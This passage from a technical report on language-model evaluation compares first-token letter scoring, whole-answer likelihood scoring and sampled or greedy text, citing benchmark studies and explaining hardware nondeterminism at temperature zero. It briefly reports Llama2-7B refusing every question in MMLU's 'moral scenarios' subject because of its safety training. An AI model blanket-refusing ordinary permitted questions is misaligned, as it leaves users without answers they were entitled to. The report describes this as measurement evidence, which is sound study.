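Here *S* is the set of spellings and *p*ₛ is the probability of each. The difference between two such scores is a pooled margin. At temperatures other than 1, the evaluator must apply the temperature to each token before adding, because dividing the pooled margin by *T* gives the wrong answer. In the example above, A's pooled lead shrinks to a fraction of a percentage point at *T* = 0.5, and B leads at *T* = 0.25. As with the two wordings of "Paris" earlier, low temperatures favour the answer whose probability is concentrated in a single token.

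### Option-order bias

A model may also favour a letter regardless of which answer it labels. The formula still holds, because sampled responses to the same prompt have the same bias. But the bias means that part of the margin has nothing to do with what the model has learned about France, and that the margin may change if someone reorders the options.

Let *d* be the model's logit preference for Paris over Lyon and *b* its logit preference for the letter A over B, and assume that they add. Paris then leads by *d* + *b* when it is option A and by *d* − *b* when it is option B. If *d* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, Paris leads by 2.5 as option A and trails by 0.5 as option B. At *T* = 1, the model picks Paris in 92% of responses when it is option A and 38% when it is option B.

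Averaging the two leads cancels *b* and leaves *d* = 1, or a share of 73%, which estimates what the model would do if it had no preference between letters. Averaging the two shares gives 65%, which is what users would see if half of them got each order. The 65% figure is therefore the better predictor of sampled answers from a product that shuffles its options.

Pasa and colleagues present the three statements in three rotated orders, so that each appears once in every position, and average each statement's log-probability rather than its share. A fixed preference for a position then helps all three equally. On a test of 1,000 English items, the system chose the three statements 324, 352 and 324 times, which is consistent with little remaining preference for a position. They didn't compare these results with a run on a single order, so it is unclear how much the rotation helped.

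### First-token choices and written answers

The best-known evidence on how often first-token scoring disagrees with written answers comes from models released in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six models tuned to follow instructions. On MMLU, the larger exam benchmark from which MMLU-Redux comes, they asked each model to select one option and "only give a single letter". They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the written response, then compared it with the most probable letter at the first token. They asked each question with the options in ten different orders and averaged the results.

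| Model | Questions where the two differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Mixtral's accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points between first-token scoring and greedy text, although the two methods gave different answers to 9% of the questions. First-token scoring was therefore an excellent proxy for Mixtral's greedy-text accuracy, but a much less reliable one for its individual answers. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on a larger scale, with an accuracy gap of about six points and different answers to more than half the questions.

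The written answers were more accurate for every model in the table, but not in every subject of the benchmark. Llama2-7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because of its safety training. First-token scoring still took the most probable letter as the model's answer to each question, so the model got credit for correct letters even though a user would have received no answers.

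Stricter instructions helped only partly. On 414 questions from American opinion surveys, asking the models to start with a single letter reduced disagreement for most of them, compared with asking them to select an option. Including an example that ended in "Answer: C" produced more disagreement than the strict instruction for five of the six models. With that example in the prompt, Llama2-70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, up from 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was copying the letter in the example. Factual benchmarks often put solved examples in the prompt too, although factual questions give a model more reason to prefer one option.

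The written answers in these main results came from greedy decoding, so the results measure agreement between two deterministic readouts. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and found that disagreement and refusals fell as it rose, while answers became less consistent across option orders. But even there, they didn't check the formula's prediction that a letter's probability matches the share of sampled responses that choose it.

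In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers show as much option-order bias as first-token answers. They again decoded greedily and added Gemma-7B, which had the largest disagreement so far, at 56.8%. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% with first-token scoring and 50.8% with its written answers. Much of the problem was probably the letter's position. Gemma usually replied in the form "Answer: C", which puts the letter at the third token, and the Llama2 models always began with a space token. Reading the letter from the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama2 made the choices slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers.

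To measure the effect of answer order, they shuffled the options several times and computed the entropy of the model's picks for each question. Entropy is 0 if the model picks the same option every time, whatever letter it is under, and 1 bit if its picks split evenly between two options.

| Model | Entropy of first-token choice | Entropy of written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
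| Gemma-7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Option order also affected the written answers, but less than it affected the first-token choices for every model except Mistral, which usually began its answer with the option letter. Gemma-7B's and Llama2-7B's written answers differed from their first-token choices on more than half the questions. For these two models, the written answers showed less bias than first-token choices that Wang and colleagues had corrected with PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it. Much of the bias that earlier studies found may therefore have come from reading first-token choices that didn't match the answers the models would have written.

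Their other measure of bias can mislead. It is the standard deviation of four accuracy rates, one for questions whose correct answer is A, one for B, and so on. On moral scenarios, Llama2-7B's written answers got the best possible score, zero, because the model refused all 895 questions and all four rates were therefore zero.

### How much of a gap is parsing

Gaps this large persist in much newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. For eight open-weight models, they compared log-probability scoring of the answer choices with scoring of greedily generated text on two of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench (30,000 multiple-choice questions) and a set of 100 security questions from MMLU. They also reran every model under a standardized setup that used the model's own chat format, allowed longer responses,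 and had a second model judge the answers. The last column below averages the standardized scores for RedSage-Bench's five tasks.

| Model | Log-probability scoring | Generated text, original extraction | Generated text, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |

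Gemma-4 appears to score 41 points lower when graded on generated text than on log-probabilities. Some or all of this gap could come from parsing errors, where the model gave the right answer but the harness failed to extract it. Berriche and colleagues applied the benchmark's three extraction rules to the same stored responses. Gemma-4 scored 2.1% when the rule required an exact match, 45.6% when it accepted any response that begins with the correct letter, and 45.7% when it searched with a pattern. The choice of rule changed the score by more than 40 points, but the gap remained even under the most lenient rule.

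Generating new responses under the standardized setup closed the gap. That setup changed the prompt format, length limits and extraction together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of each. It does show that the low score was a poor indicator of which answers Gemma-4 would choose. The log-probabilities were a far better guide than that score to the accuracy of its generated text once the setup worked.

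Parsing explains almost none of Qwen3.6's gap, because its generated text scored about 86% under all three extraction rules and 87% in the standardized run. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the gap most likely arose because log-probability scoring measured its choice before it had reasoned. Under the benchmark's original settings, generation stopped at a newline, which cut off the model's reasoning and gave it a score of 0%. The scores in the table come from runs without that stop.

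On the 100 MMLU questions, however, Qwen3.6 scored 80% by log-probability and 57% by generated text. An evaluator can't assume that log-probability scoring always understates a reasoning model, because the direction of the gap can differ between benchmarks. The standardized run raised the generated score to 88%, so the 57% was again a poor measure of what the model could answer.

Agreement between the two scores isn't enough either. GPT-OSS's scores on RedSage-Bench differ by only 1.2 points, but both readouts had failed. The standardized run scored about 85%, and guessing among four options would score 25%. For the other five models in the comparison, including Llama-3.3, the two scores differed by 0.3 to 5.2 points.

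The score also depends on how a harness counts unparsed responses. On the multiple-choice part of CTI-Bench, another of the audited benchmarks, Llama-3.3 scored 66.1% when the harness counted only responses from which it could extract an answer, and 24.7% when it counted every question. Dividing the second score by the first shows that the harness extracted an answer from about 37% of the responses. The model's accuracy could have been anywhere from 24.7%, if the other 63% were all wrong, to 87%, if they were all right, and the parsed responses can't narrow this range.

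Ignoring the unparsed responses works only if the rest are representative. It would have worked well for Llama-3.3, which scored 65.6% under the standardized setup, but not for Gemma-4, which scored 52.9% on the responses the harness could parse and 74.4% in the standardized run. On a different CTI-Bench task, which asks for a code identifying the type of software weakness, the harness parsed two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses and reported 100% accuracy because both were correct.

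In the same audit, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 500 questions from CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark, both greedily and with sampling. CyberMetric specifies a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, but its published code sets neither. For eight of the models, the two scores differed by three points or less. Primus-Merged, a small model specialized for cybersecurity, went from 17.2% with greedy decoding to 57.2% with sampling. Its greedy responses often continued the text of the instructions instead of answering, while its sampled responses more often used the required format. Of its 274 answers whose grade changed with sampling, 237 went from incorrect to correct. Greedy text can therefore badly understate sampled accuracy, even when the answer is one letter, if the most probable opening doesn't lead to an answer.

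### Two readouts from one response

When log-probability scoring and generation use separate runs, gaps between their results are hard to explain because the prompt and settings may also differ. Huang, Lin and Lin (2026), in *TCMQA*, avoid this by taking both readouts from the same greedy response. Their benchmark contains 38,279 five-option questions from licensing examinations in traditional Chinese medicine, and they tested 29 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. The harness generates up to 16 tokens per question and searches the text for option letters. It also records the most probable letter at the first token position and that letter's margin over the runner-up.

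If the generated text contains no letter but the first-token choice is correct, the model may know the answer but have failed to follow the format. The design identifies such cases for each question without a second run. It can't prove that the model knows the answer, since the correct letter can score highest by chance. The 16-token limit also cuts off a model that needs to reason before answering.

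According to the published description, the harness's text readout collects every character from A to E in the response. Taken literally, this rule would count "Answer: C" as choosing both A and C, and mark it wrong when C is correct. Evaluators who copy the design should check that disagreements between the readouts aren't caused by parsing errors like this one.

The software returns log-probabilities for only a certain number of top tokens, and Huang and colleagues set the log-probability of any missing letter to minus infinity. If only one letter is on the list, its margin becomes infinite, even though a missing letter could be just below the cutoff. The list shows only that the margin is at least the gap between the leading letter and the last token returned.

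Huang and colleagues used the margins to study calibration, or how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. They grouped each model's answers by margin and measured each group's accuracy. Accuracy rose with the margin in every model family, but the useful range of margins differed between families by a factor of nearly ten. Some Qwen2.5 and Gemma-4 models had margins as large as 20, while in the Qwen3.5 models the same rise in accuracy occurred over a much narrower range.

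The gap between a model's average margin on right answers and its average margin on wrong answers also varied widely. It was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, although the two have similar accuracy. For Gemma-3-1B and OLMo-2-13B, it was below 1. An evaluator therefore can't treat answers above a fixed margin, such as 3, as reliable in every model.

This doesn't contradict the formula. At *T* = 1, a margin of 3 between two letters means that any model meeting the conditions samples the leader about 95% of the time, whether or not the leader is correct. At a margin of 20, the odds against the other letter are nearly 500 million to one, so sampling would essentially never produce it, but a model that has learned something false can have that margin in favour of the wrong answer. Calibration against an answer key shows how far to trust the model, but it doesn't test whether the margin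 predicts the model's sampled answers. Huang and colleagues drew no samples.

### Checks before trusting a margin

The most useful check costs nothing extra. The evaluator adds up the probability that all the option letters hold at the first position, using the product's temperature. Call this sum *S*, and let *q* be the leading letter's share of it. Responses that open with the leading letter make up *Sq* of the total. Those that open with something other than a letter make up 1 − *S*, and anywhere from none to all of them could go on to choose the same option. If responses that open with a letter stick to it, the leading option's share of all responses lies between

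$$Sq \quad \text{and} \quad Sq + (1-S)$$

| Probability held by the letters, *S* | Leading letter's share of it, *q* | Possible share of sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 87% to 88% |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 79% to 89% |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 53% to 93% |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 2% to 99% |

The width of the range is 1 − *S*, so the evaluator can choose an acceptable error and set aside the questions where 1 − *S* exceeds it. Averaging *S* over the benchmark isn't enough, because the letters may hold nearly all the probability on most questions and almost none on the sensitive ones that the model tends to refuse.

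If *S* is low throughout, the evaluator can check how a few dozen generated responses begin. Adding the usual opening to the prompt, such as "The answer is", may move nearly all the probability onto the letters. But it also makes a refusal or a chain of thought much less likely, so the margin is measured on a different prompt from the one users send. For a model that often refuses or reasons first, generating text is safer.

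The evaluator pools the probabilities of each letter's spellings before calculating *S*, since otherwise an alternative spelling counts as a token that isn't a letter. The list of most probable tokens shows which spellings the model uses. Lower-case "a" and capital "A" need particular care in English, because either may begin an ordinary sentence. The evaluator can generate a few responses from each spelling and include the spelling only if those responses go on to choose that option. Candidate answers that take several tokens, such as names, need whole-answer scoring instead.

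Shuffling is the only check that requires more passes. With four options, four rotated orders put each option under each letter once. This takes four times the compute of a single order, but still far less than sampling full responses. The evaluator then compares which option leads in each order, regardless of its letter. If Paris leads in every order, the choice doesn't depend on the letters, although Paris's share may. If a different option leads in some orders, the margin from one order doesn't reliably predict the margins from the others, and the average of the four shares is the better estimate for a product that shuffles its options. If the product always lists them in one order, the margin from that order is the right one to use, even though it includes the bias.

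## Scoring whole answers by their likelihood

Most factual answers are names, dates or short phrases that take several tokens, and many questions come without lettered options. Whole-answer scoring can handle both. At temperature 1 with no truncation, the probability a model assigns to a text is the chance of sampling it. Whole-answer scores are still often an imperfect proxy for sampled answers, because evaluators adjust the scores before comparing them and because one answer can have many wordings.

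### Four scoring rules

The basic score is the candidate's log-probability, summed over its tokens as before. The three common alternatives all start from it:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \log P(a \mid x)$$

$$s_{\text{token}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{m} \qquad s_{\text{byte}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{b} \qquad s_{\text{corrected}} = s_{\text{sum}} - \log P(a \mid x_0)$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the candidate, *b* is its length in bytes (one per unaccented letter or space), and *x*₀ is a short prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so the sum tends to favour short candidates. Dividing by length is meant to offset this. Length in bytes, unlike length in tokens, doesn't depend on how a particular model splits text. The corrected score measures how much the question raises the candidate's probability, so a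 phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

Suppose that, for some question, the one-token answer "Chad" has a log-probability of −2.0 and the three-token answer "Burkina Faso" has a total log-probability of −3.0. Without the question, their log-probabilities are −4.0 and −4.5.

| Rule | Chad | Burkina Faso | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −3.0 | Chad |
| Per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | Burkina Faso |
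| Per byte | −0.50 | −0.25 | Burkina Faso |
| Corrected | 2.0 | 1.5 | Chad |

The model samples "Chad" 13.5% of the time and "Burkina Faso" 5.0% of the time, yet "Burkina Faso" scores highest under both length-normalized rules. It would also have the highest corrected score if its log-probability without the question were −6.0 instead of −4.5.

The per-token mean is higher for answers with predictable endings. Once a model has written the first piece of "Burkina Faso", the rest is nearly certain, so the three tokens might have log-probabilities of −2.9, −0.05 and −0.05. The last two barely change the probability of the whole answer, but they raise the mean from −2.9 to −1.0. If the tokenizer split the same name into six pieces, the mean could be −0.5, even if the model gave that answer just as often.

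Only the sum estimates how often a text is sampled, and it must include the token that marks the end of the response. Without that token, the sum gives the probability that a response *begins* with the candidate. "Guinea" can then never score lower than "Guinea-Bissau" if the tokens of "Guinea" are also the first tokens of "Guinea-Bissau", because every response that begins with the longer name also begins with the shorter one.

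Temperature is also harder to account for than it is with single-letter answers. Once two candidates differ in one token, the model computes different logits for each at the positions that follow, and the softmax sums no longer cancel. The evaluator has to apply the temperature to all the logits at every position, because dividing the final margin by *T* gives the wrong odds.

### How much the rule changes a score

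Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared these rules, apart from the per-byte one, on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Those models are now far out of date, but the comparison shows how much can depend on the rule. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy in percent was:

| Benchmark | Sum | Per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
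| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The same model's accuracy on the same OpenBookQA questions is 33% or 58%, depending on the scoring rule. The corrected score did best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model, but each of the three rules did best in at least one case.

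In these exceptions, part of the higher score probably comes from how the candidates are written rather than from knowledge of the fact. HellaSwag's wrong endings were written by GPT-2 and often read strangely, so a natural-sounding ending is more likely to be correct, and the correction removes that clue. On ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases that are likely even without the question.

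Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why dividing by length can help. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a text is a rough guide to how improbable the text is without the question. Dividing by length would then be a crude version of the correction.

That is a reason to expect better accuracy against an answer key, but not a better match with sampled answers. An evaluator who picks whichever rule scores highest may end up with one that matches sampled answers less well. Evaluators should at least report the rule with the score, because software packages use different rules, including on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

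### Competition between wordings

Even scoring by the plain sum can select an answer the model seldom gives. Suppose a wrong answer has one wording, with probability 0.20, and the correct answer has four wordings, with probability 0.12 each. The wrong answer then has a log-likelihood 0.51 higher than whichever correct wording the benchmark lists. But sampled responses are correct 48% of the time and give that wrong answer only 20% of the time.

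Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't listed. In another, GPT-3 scores "USA" higher than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the correct option reads "U.S. of A."

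To isolate the effect, they reversed a set of questions about causes. For one question, they scored the same statement about the bar closing after each possible reason, instead of scoring each reason after "The bar closed because". The scored text is then identical for every option, so different wordings can't compete for probability. In the original direction, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, a roughly 55-fold drop in probability for nearly the same answer. In the reversed direction, the log-probability stayed at about −12.

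This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence that competition is the main reason the sum does badly. Reversing the questions raised the sum's accuracy for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three.

The quantity that matters for sampled answers is the total over all wordings. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, define an answer's probability this way:

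$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = \text{answer}} P(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every complete response *y* that gives the answer, and whole-answer scoring computes one term of it. A single score that includes the end marker is therefore a lower bound on the answer's share at the temperature used for scoring. In the example, scoring one correct wording and the wrong answer puts the correct answer's share between 12% and 80%. Scoring all four correct wordings narrows the range to between 48% and 80%. To combine the scores, the evaluator adds probabilities, not log-probabilities, and counts each distinct response once.

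Listing an answer's possible wordings in advance is hard. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and had a judge model compare them with a reference answer. Exact matching would have caught only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, even though the prompt asked for just the name. Sampling avoids this problem because the evaluator groups the wordings after seeing them.

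### A correct answer against one distractor

Some evaluations score only two answers per question, the correct one and a chosen wrong one (a distractor), and report the margin between their scores. A positive margin shows that the model is more likely to write the correct answer than the distractor, but it does not measure how often the model writes either.

In this report's opening example, Paris led Lyon by 3.0 and had 77% of the probability. A correct answer with a probability of 2% also leads a distractor with 0.1% by 3.0, but the remaining 97.9% could all belong to a different wrong answer.

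Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalized probability |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.036 |

"Volvo" has a positive margin over "BMW engines", so an evaluator who compared only those two answers might conclude that the model knows the manufacturer. But "Volvo" trails "BMW" by more than 4. Length normalization also ranks "BMW Group" above "Volvo", although the model is roughly twelve times as likely to write "Volvo".

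Across a whole dataset, a model can score the correct answer above most distractors but rarely generate it. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, tested what Qwen3-4B knew about small cities before they trained it on facts from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. They compared the mean log-probability per token of each correct answer with that of five distractors, taken where possible from questions of the same kind. The model preferred the correct answer in 71% of pairs, with an average margin of 3.87, but generated it exactly for only 8.1% of the questions. Guessing would get about 6.7%, since some of the questions are yes/no or multiple choice.

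The two percentages measure different things, and exact matching misses correct answers that are worded differently. But ranking the correct answer above one distractor at a time is much easier than ranking it above every possible answer. If the five comparisons were independent, a model that got each right with probability 0.71 would get all five right only 18% of the time.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the real place names with codes, the average margin fell from 3.87 to 0.26, which suggests that the margins for the real names depended on something the model learned in training. Margins are better suited to this kind of comparison than to predicting what the model says. If an evaluation does use them for prediction, the best distractors are the wrong answers the model gives when sampled.

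### The case for likelihoods

For some purposes, likelihoods are a better measurement than generated text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested what models have learned about language both by prompting them for judgments and by directly measuring the probabilities they assign. The prompted judgments were generally worse, and they became less consistent with the direct measurements as the prompts moved further from next-word prediction. A model that fails when prompted may therefore still have the knowledge being tested.

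This argument is strong when the aim is to find out what a model has learned. But its evidence is about language rather than facts, and it doesn't make likelihoods a better predictor of what users read.

Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) give a more practical argument in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a benchmark of 1,500 new three-option questions in graduate-level computational mathematics. They score options by log-probability because this avoids answer extraction and random draws, which makes the results repeatable, and because the order and phrasing of the options can sway a generated choice.

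Gemma-4's 41-point gap in the cybersecurity audit showed the value of avoiding extraction, but a repeatable score isn't necessarily accurate. If a product samples its answers, users see variation between draws, so a readout that removes that variation has to be checked against samples like any other. Likelihood scoring removes the effect of option order if the model scores each option without seeing the others. Likelihoods are still sensitive to phrasing, because different wordings of an answer compete for probability and the length rule affects how each wording scores.

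To test open-weight models on the benchmark, Raimondi and colleagues ranked the options by mean log-probability per token. They couldn't get these probabilities for the closed models, so they prompted those for an option number at temperature zero. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 89.4% and the best closed one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9%. Because the two scores come from different methods, the 1.5-point difference is poor evidence about which model is better at mathematics.

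Some evidence also suggests that likelihood scores vary less than generated answers when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of personas, such as "You are a migrant", before exam questions from MMLU. The standard deviation of accuracy across personas averaged 1.3 percentage points with likelihood scoring and 2.0 with generated answers. However, they scored option letters rather than whole answers, and tested only one small model this way. The difference could mean that generation adds noise, or that likelihoods miss changes that users would see.

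### Likelihood ranking and prompting as models grow

If likelihoods and prompted answers measured the same thing, both should improve together as models get larger. In September 2026, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested this in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, using 95 open-weight models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets.

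For the likelihood test, another model rewrote each question and option as a statement, so a question about the capital of France would become "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Lyon" and so on. The tested model's choice was the statement with the lowest perplexity, the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token. For the prompting test, the tested model saw the question with all its options and generated the letter of its answer greedily.

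Accuracy at ranking statements rose slowly with model size and stayed within a fairly narrow range, while prompted accuracy rose steeply. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, and large ones did much better. Tuning a model to follow instructions lowered the size at which prompting became the more accurate method. An evaluator who tracked progress by ranking statements would therefore have missed most of the improvement in prompted answers.

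Likelihood scoring does not inherently fall behind prompted accuracy as models grow. In a control on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues kept the question and all the options in the prompt and scored each option's likelihood in that context. Accuracy under this scoring rose with model size at a similar rate to prompted accuracy, with no significant difference between the slopes. However, the correlation between the two scores across models was only 0.54, so even this form of likelihood scoring loosely predicted a particular model's prompted accuracy.

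They attribute the main result to the difference between preferring one statement over others and using that preference to choose an answer, a skill that instruction tuning strengthens. The scoring rule may also have contributed. Perplexity averages over the whole statement, including the words every option shares, and these don't cancel in a mean as they do in a sum.

Suppose the shared words have a total log-probability of −30 over ten tokens. One option adds −2.0 in one token and another adds −6.0 in three. The sums are −32 and −36, so the first is about 55 times as likely. The means are −2.91 and −2.77, so the second scores higher. The mean favors longer options because it spreads the low log-probability of the question's words over more tokens. Bondielli and colleagues checked that the statements kept their meaning and mostly shared a template. They acknowledge that wording can still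 affect the scores, but they didn't compare the mean with the sum.

The study used greedy decoding for its prompted answers, so it doesn't show which likelihood score comes closest to sampled answers. It also aimed to exclude reasoning models, for which the gap between scoring an answer and working one out may be even larger.

### What a model can rank and what it will say

A model can also contain the information needed to recognize an answer that it almost never gives. Gekhman and colleagues measured this on about 1,700 questions with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and added the reference answer if no sample had produced it. They then scored the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one ranked higher:

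$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[s(c) > s(w)\right]$$

Here *C* and *W* are the sets of correct and wrong candidates, *s* is a scoring method, and the bracket equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 for the whole formula means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

They compared four scoring methods. The first two were the answer's probability and its length-normalized version. The third was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The last was a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict correctness from the model's internal state as it processes a question and answer.

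The probe ranked answers best for every model and every type of question, beating the next-best method by an average of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The "True" score came second throughout. In the Volvo case, the probability-based score ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no sample was correct in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

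The probe would rarely rank the right answer above so many wrong ones by chance, so the result is good evidence that the model's internal state contains information its answers don't. It is less clear how much of this information counts as the model's knowledge, because the probe learned to read that state from labeled examples. In these cases, the reference answer was also the only candidate the model hadn't written, and the probe might be detecting that difference. The models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

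The same samples show how far each way of choosing an answer is from what a user would get. These are average accuracies over the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| Greedy text | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample the probe ranks first | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
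| A correct sample, whenever there is one | 44.3% |

The first row shows the accuracy a user gets by asking once at temperature 1. Choosing answers by probability overstates that accuracy by nine points, and greedy decoding overstates it by eight. For Gemma, the greedy score is 22.7%, double the sampled score of 11.3%. These gaps are much larger than those on the knowledge benchmarks that Song and colleagues tested, even though the answers here are just names. They are probably larger because the facts are obscure, like the year of the treaty in the earlier example.

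The likelihood of an answer is at least tied to what the model will say, because a complete text with a very low probability will seldom appear in samples. A probe's score and the probability of "True" have no such tie, but they can help find out what a model could be made to reveal. Gekhman and colleagues note that this is a safety concern if sensitive information surfaces unexpectedly. If a given answer is absent from a thousand samples, we can say with 95% confidence that its share is below about 0.3% for that prompt and those sampling settings. The model may still have the information, and a different prompt might bring it out.

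## Repeating a run at temperature zero, and what hosted models expose

Two identical requests at temperature zero can produce different text, even though evaluators often choose greedy decoding or likelihood scoring because neither involves random draws and they expect a second run to match the first. Several recent hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers, don't accept a temperature of zero.

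### Why identical requests diverge

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Computing each logit involves many long sums, which the software splits into parts so that a graphics processor (GPU) can add them in parallel. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. Changing any of these can shift the logits slightly.

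These shifts don't change which token greedy decoding picks unless the top two are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.500 and 0.499, the logit margin is about 0.002, and a slightly larger error can reverse their order. Every later token depends on this choice, so the rest of the text can then differ too.

The size of the errors depends on the number format. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps so few digits that neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, compared with about two millionths in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a flip in BF16. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit margin in the first run is 0.125, and the other tokens' probabilities barely change relative to that of "have", so the flip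 looks like the effect of a single rounding step in the logit of "know".

Answers with small logit margins are the ones at risk of changing when a run is repeated at temperature zero. If rounding can move the difference between two logits by 0.25, for example, it could change a one-letter answer with a margin of 0.05 but not one with a margin of 7. For a longer response, the evaluator needs the smallest margin at any position up to and including the answer, because a different token earlier in the response can change the answer.

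Long responses have more positions where this can happen. Suppose one token in a thousand is a near-tie that flips. A 10-token response then changes about 1% of the time, a 1,000-token response 63% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of thought almost always. The final answer may still be the same, since many flips only change the wording.

### The spread across hardware and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running the same greedy evaluation under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They tested two reasoning models, limited to 32,768 output tokens, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, limited to 2,048. The benchmarks covered mathematics and programming.

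The table shows how much results varied across the 12 configurations. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of response length for each question, averaged over the questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | Length on AIME, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 tokens |
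| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 tokens |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the largest variation. That figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores, so the highest and lowest scores must be at least 17 points apart. But it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

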